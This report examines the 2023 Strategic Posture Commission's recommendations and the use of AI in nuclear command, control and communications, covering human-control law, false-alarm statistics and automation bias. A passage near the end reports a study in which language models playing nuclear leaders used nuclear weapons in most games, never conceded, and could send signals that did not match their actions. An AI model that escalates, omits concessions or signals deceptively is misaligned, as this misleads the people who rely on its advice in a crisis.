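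Republicans lost both chambers in that month's elections, so they will not be able to pass another such bill on their own once the new Congress meets in January 2027. The program's deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that the earlier money protects the program from the stopgap budget for now. This way of funding the program is close to the opposite of the steady, bipartisan funding the commissioners had asked for.

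The commissioners wanted the Missile Defense Agency, which develops missile defense systems, to hand their operation and maintenance to the military services by 1 October 2024 so that it could concentrate on research and testing. The handover did not happen. The agency's budget for the fiscal year that began that day still included money to maintain systems already in the field. Congress had shown little interest in the idea. Less than a year before the commission reported, it had repealed a law that required a similar transfer.

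### Allies

The commissioners wanted the government to consult meaningfully with allies before any change to its strategic posture. A new deployment, a cut or a treaty can quickly change how much an ally trusts the American promise of nuclear protection, and an ally that loses confidence may build its own nuclear weapons or give in to pressure from a neighbor. Several of the commission's proposals, such as theater weapons in Asia, could also need allies to agree to host the weapons.

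The commissioners met allied governments while preparing their report. Scher said at the Atlantic Council that NATO had let its understanding of nuclear matters decline since the Cold War and needed to rebuild it. This decline weakens consultation, because officials who do not know the subject can approve American plans or worry about them but cannot help shape them.

One objection to consultation is that it gives allies a claim on American forces without making them pay for their own defense. The commissioners partly accepted this, since they wanted allies to contribute more to the common posture. The Trump administration has taken that demand much further. At the NATO summit in June 2025, the allies agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of their national income by 2035. In its January 2026 defense strategy, the Pentagon told Europeans to take primary responsibility for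 their own conventional defense, with less American help.

Larger European armies would fit the commission's argument for strong conventional forces. By the same argument, if American troops leave before those armies are ready, reliance on nuclear weapons would increase in the meantime, and the allies would need more reassurance about those weapons.

Formal consultation with some allies has continued. A US-South Korean group on nuclear planning, created in 2023, met in December 2025. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. In July 2025, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their own nuclear forces, which looks like a precaution in case the United States proves unreliable.

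Top-level decisions have come with less warning. In October 2025 Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and gave no sign that he had consulted any ally first. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear weapons. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, described allies as "on edge", partly because they feared Trump would stray into other subjects. The three leaders agreed on nothing that changed US forces, so the meeting did not break the commission's rule, but allies who depend on those forces did not take part.

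### Arms control

The commissioners left room for arms control, but said the government should first settle on a strategy for deterring Russia and China together, then work out the forces that strategy requires, and only then decide what limits it could accept. On this view, a negotiator who starts with the limits may give away weapons the country later needs.

The commissioners expected no arms control treaty soon but recommended research on verification to prepare for one. New START counted warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, which inspectors could check at known bases. The commissioners wanted to make possible a treaty on "all nuclear weapon types", which would also cover theater weapons and warheads in storage. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a bunker was a real warhead without learning how it was built, which no treaty has required.

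Where agreements were out of reach, the commissioners favored risk reduction, meaning steps such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests that make each side's behavior more predictable without limiting its weapons. Washington and Moscow have exchanged such notices under a 1988 agreement so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. These steps are easier to agree on than cuts because neither side has to give up weapons, but they do not slow a buildup.

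Arms controllers object that the sequence treats the threat as fixed. If the United States needs two warheads for every Chinese silo, then limiting silos would lower the American requirement, but a planner who calculates the requirement first will miss that reduction. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service add that the commission put weapons ahead of diplomacy and proposed steps at odds with US disarmament obligations. At the Atlantic Council, Rusten argued that arms control should include informal commitments and cooperative arrangements as well as treaties.

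Creedon agreed there that the country needed a broad range of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the commissioners pointed out that neither Russia nor China was willing to talk. This was a fair description of 2023, since Russia had stopped allowing New START inspections and suspended its part in the treaty that February. The commissioners' reply is a better defense against the charge of neglecting diplomacy than against the point about silos, because a government can work out which limits would help it most before anyone agrees to negotiate.

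The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, a month before the Pentagon began its nuclear strategy review. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control specialists Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia discussed a successor.

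Six months later a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and technical. No treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals, so both countries are free to load more warheads onto their missiles.

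Trump's stated goal for the Shenzhen summit was denuclearization. He, Xi and Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for that dialogue and did not mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals. China has always refused three-way talks on cuts, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

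The promised dialogue is closer to the risk reduction the commissioners proposed than to the treaty Trump has wanted since his first term. China's foreign minister said officials from the three countries would stay in touch. That contact would be enough to start work on something like a three-way system of launch notices. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

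## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine off the coast perhaps half that. In that time, NC3 has to detect the launch, warn the president and transmit any order the president decides to give. People who want AI in the system hope it will save some of those minutes or make better use of them.

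### From sensor to order

Satellites with infrared sensors usually detect a missile launch first, because they can pick up the heat of the rocket engine within about a minute. Ground radars detect the missile several minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Radar works on a different physical principle, so a fire or a glint of sunlight that sets off a false alarm in the satellites should not set one off in the radars. Software already helps sort these signals. Newer AI could compare a heat source with thousands of earlier ones and estimate what kind of rocket produced it.

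Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado then assess whether the country is under attack and how confident they are. They consider the sensor data along with intelligence, such as whether Russian submarines have left port. AI could combine these sources faster than the officers can, but it would also have to weigh them against each other, which is a large part of the officers' judgment.

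If the threat looks serious, the Pentagon's command center connects the president with senior advisers and the head of Strategic Command. The president hears the assessment and the available options, and may have less than ten minutes to choose. AI could summarize the evidence, forecast the other side's response, or adjust the options to fit the attack under way. All of this is decision support, in which software informs the person who makes the choice.

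Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no adviser has a veto. After the president confirms his or her identity with a code, the command center sends a short encrypted message to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check it against their own codes. AI could find a working radio route if an attack had destroyed part of the network, or detect an intruder trying to forge a message.

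The commissioners recommended modernizing this system and defending it against cyberattack. At the House hearing, Creedon said it gets little discussion because so much of it is secret. She wanted accurate, resilient early-warning systems that did not present "a very large target at the outset". Several satellites would be harder to knock out than one. She also said the system must always give the president time and options. Kyl said that China and Russia regarded American satellites as the "soft underbelly" of the US posture.

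The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection for nuclear forces included $79 billion for modernizing command, communications and early warning. Much of the old equipment predates modern software, so replacing it is also the main opportunity to add AI.

### What the commissioners wrote about AI

In their report, the commissioners treated AI mostly as one of several new technologies that could upset the military balance. They named it as a possible source of surprise (pp. 22–23, 64) and asked the secretary of defense to analyze its effect on strategic stability (p. 24). They described generative AI as both a risk and an opportunity for nuclear forces (p. 35).

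The 2023 Strategic Posture Commission came closest to addressing the use of AI in nuclear decisions on page 71 of its report. It suggested that AI's ability to recognize patterns could reduce miscalculation, and it called for ethical limits and the "deliberate incorporation of human decision-making". On page 73 it discussed research funding. It did not specify in either passage what AI may do inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

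The wording on page 71 would allow very different systems. In one, software marks possible launches on a screen, and an officer checks the original sensor data before reporting anything. In another, software discards most of the data, reports a 97 percent chance of attack and gives the officer 30 seconds to agree. A person decides in both cases, but only the first officer has any basis for disagreeing with the software.

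The commissioners also left open how to test these AI systems. Nobody has launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test warning software on exercises, simulations and ordinary rocket launches. A good score on simulated attacks shows that the software recognizes the kinds of attack its designers imagined, but a real attack might look different. The commissioners set no acceptable error rate and did not say who should decide whether a system had passed.

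This vagueness is partly due to timing, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the commissioners had already been working for four months. Still, they could have drawn on a clearer rule that the Biden administration had published a year before their report.

### Law and policy on human control

That rule comes from the administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the crews who carry out an order, and "informing" covers the officers who tell the president whether an attack is happening. The review did not specify which actions are critical.

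The administration had trouble getting other countries to accept similar language. The State Department included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that dozens of governments endorsed that November. Britain, France and the United States had already made the commitment in 2022.

China accepted a narrower version when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", their first common position on the subject. Neither had to give up much, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not mention the information a leader would use to decide, and they created no way to check compliance.

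Congress acted the next month in the new defense authorization act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI should not weaken "nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons work or how crews confirm that an order is genuine, or by eroding the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the provision with the position that Biden and Xi had taken.

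The last phrase is weaker than the 2022 policy because it covers executing the president's decisions but not informing them. If a software error led the president to believe that 200 missiles were on their way and to order retaliation, and human crews turned their keys, every step of the execution would have involved a positive human action. Bad warning data arguably compromises "nuclear safeguards", but Congress did not define that term in the section.

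Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision, describes it more generously in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, calling it the first US policy on AI in NC3, although it was only the first in statute. Encode also says the policy allows AI in early warning. Lawmakers wrote that AI presents opportunities to strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks", but protecting a network from hackers is different from interpreting its sensor data. That sentence is also only a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, so it neither permits nor forbids anything.

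Section 1638 contains no test, deadline, reporting duty or penalty. Congress has been much more exact elsewhere. In the authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it required the Air Force to report the B-21 bomber's costs and milestones in six-month steps and had the government's chief auditor review the results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Under a similar requirement for AI in NC3, lawmakers would at least learn which tasks the military had given to software.

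The statute, Section 1638, has one advantage over the 2022 policy in that it will remain until Congress changes it. A new administration can drop its predecessor's posture review, and the nuclear strategy review that began in March 2026 may replace the 2022 language on informing the president.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He testified to Congress the following March that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop. His plans therefore concentrate AI in decision support, the area the statute covers least.

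### Whether AI would reduce miscalculation

Military officials such as Cotton, and analysts at the Heritage Foundation, argue that AI could help leaders understand a crisis sooner and more accurately. Past false alarms lend some support to this argument. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. In January 1995, Russian radar crews identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

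Software that compared each alarm with recent exercises and announced launches might have caught both errors. An ordinary database could do much of this. The software would also add information without hiding any, because an officer told that an alarm matches a Norwegian notice can look at the notice.

AI is harder to justify when it has to judge whether an attack is real. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors record 1,000 harmless events a year that look somewhat like a launch, and that the system mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and the system detects it 99 percent of the time. Over a century, the system would average 10 false alarms from 100,000 harmless events and 0.99 correct alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be false.

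If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, reducing them to one a century, and attacks also came once a century, about half of all alarms would be false, down from 91 percent. But if attacks came only once in a thousand years, 91 percent of the improved system's alarms would still be false.

A second sensor helps more, provided its errors are independent of the first's. If the original system, with its 10 false alarms a century, were paired with a radar that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, both would report the same false attack only 0.1 times a century, and about nine in ten joint alarms would be real. But if one AI model interpreted both sets of data, and misread the radar data half the time when it had misread the satellite data, it would confirm five false attacks a century, and only about one in six joint alarms would be real. Merging two warning channels to save time could therefore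 remove most of the benefit of having two.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If the chance of an attack during a tense week is 1 percent and the sensors record 20 harmless events, an alarm that week would be real about 83 percent of the time, given the original error rates. If the true chance of attack were 0.1 percent, the figure would be 33 percent. Sensors cannot measure that chance, so someone has to estimate it from what the other government wants and fears. Software that reports a single probability of attack has such an estimate built into it, and the officer reading the report may not know what the estimate is.

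### What a person in the loop can check

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles and he distrusted the new system. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Petrov's judgment was useful because he knew things the computer did not use in its assessment and was willing to act on them.

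People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had very little time, accepted this classification.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. Training should therefore help, though the participants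 were members of the public with nothing at stake, unlike an officer with four minutes to report an attack.

More accurate warning software can lead to more false alarms reaching the president if it makes crews careless. In the example with 10 false alarms a century, suppose that a careful crew rejects nine, so one reaches the president as a believed attack. New software cuts the false alarms to five, but the crew comes to trust it and rejects only half of them, so 2.5 reach the president. If the software had cut false alarms to one, the same careless crew would have passed on only 0.5, which is fewer than before. Automation bias is therefore not a decisive objection to AI in warning, but the military has to test crews and software together, because the software's accuracy alone cannot show whether the president will get better information.

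Critics argue more broadly that if software selects what the officers see, and other software summarizes what they report, a president can be fully in control of the decision and still base it on a machine's mistake. The Arms Control Association has published this objection, as has the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which interviewed 32 experts for a study of AI and nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI center, strongly supported military AI but said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

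Language models raise another difficulty if staff use them to forecast an enemy's behavior or draft options. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

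At least one side used theater nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever made concessions or surrendered, even when it was losing badly, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

Twenty-one games are a small sample, newer models have replaced all three that played, and Payne gave the models the role of national leader, which no government proposes to do. The models also had no population to protect when they were losing. The absence of concessions is still relevant to decision support. A president who asks for options needs to hear about those that would end a crisis by conceding something. A model that never chooses such options may also rank them too low or leave them out, and the president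 would not know what was missing.

In a 2025 policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists asked the Pentagon, Strategic Command and other agencies to write a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3, covering automation bias, false outputs and software that an enemy could exploit. This is more practical than another general promise of human control. The assessment could set different rules for different tasks. Evaluators can judge software that finds a radio route by whether the message arrives. For software that interprets an attack, officers would need the original data, a second channel that does not depend on the same model, and enough time to use both.
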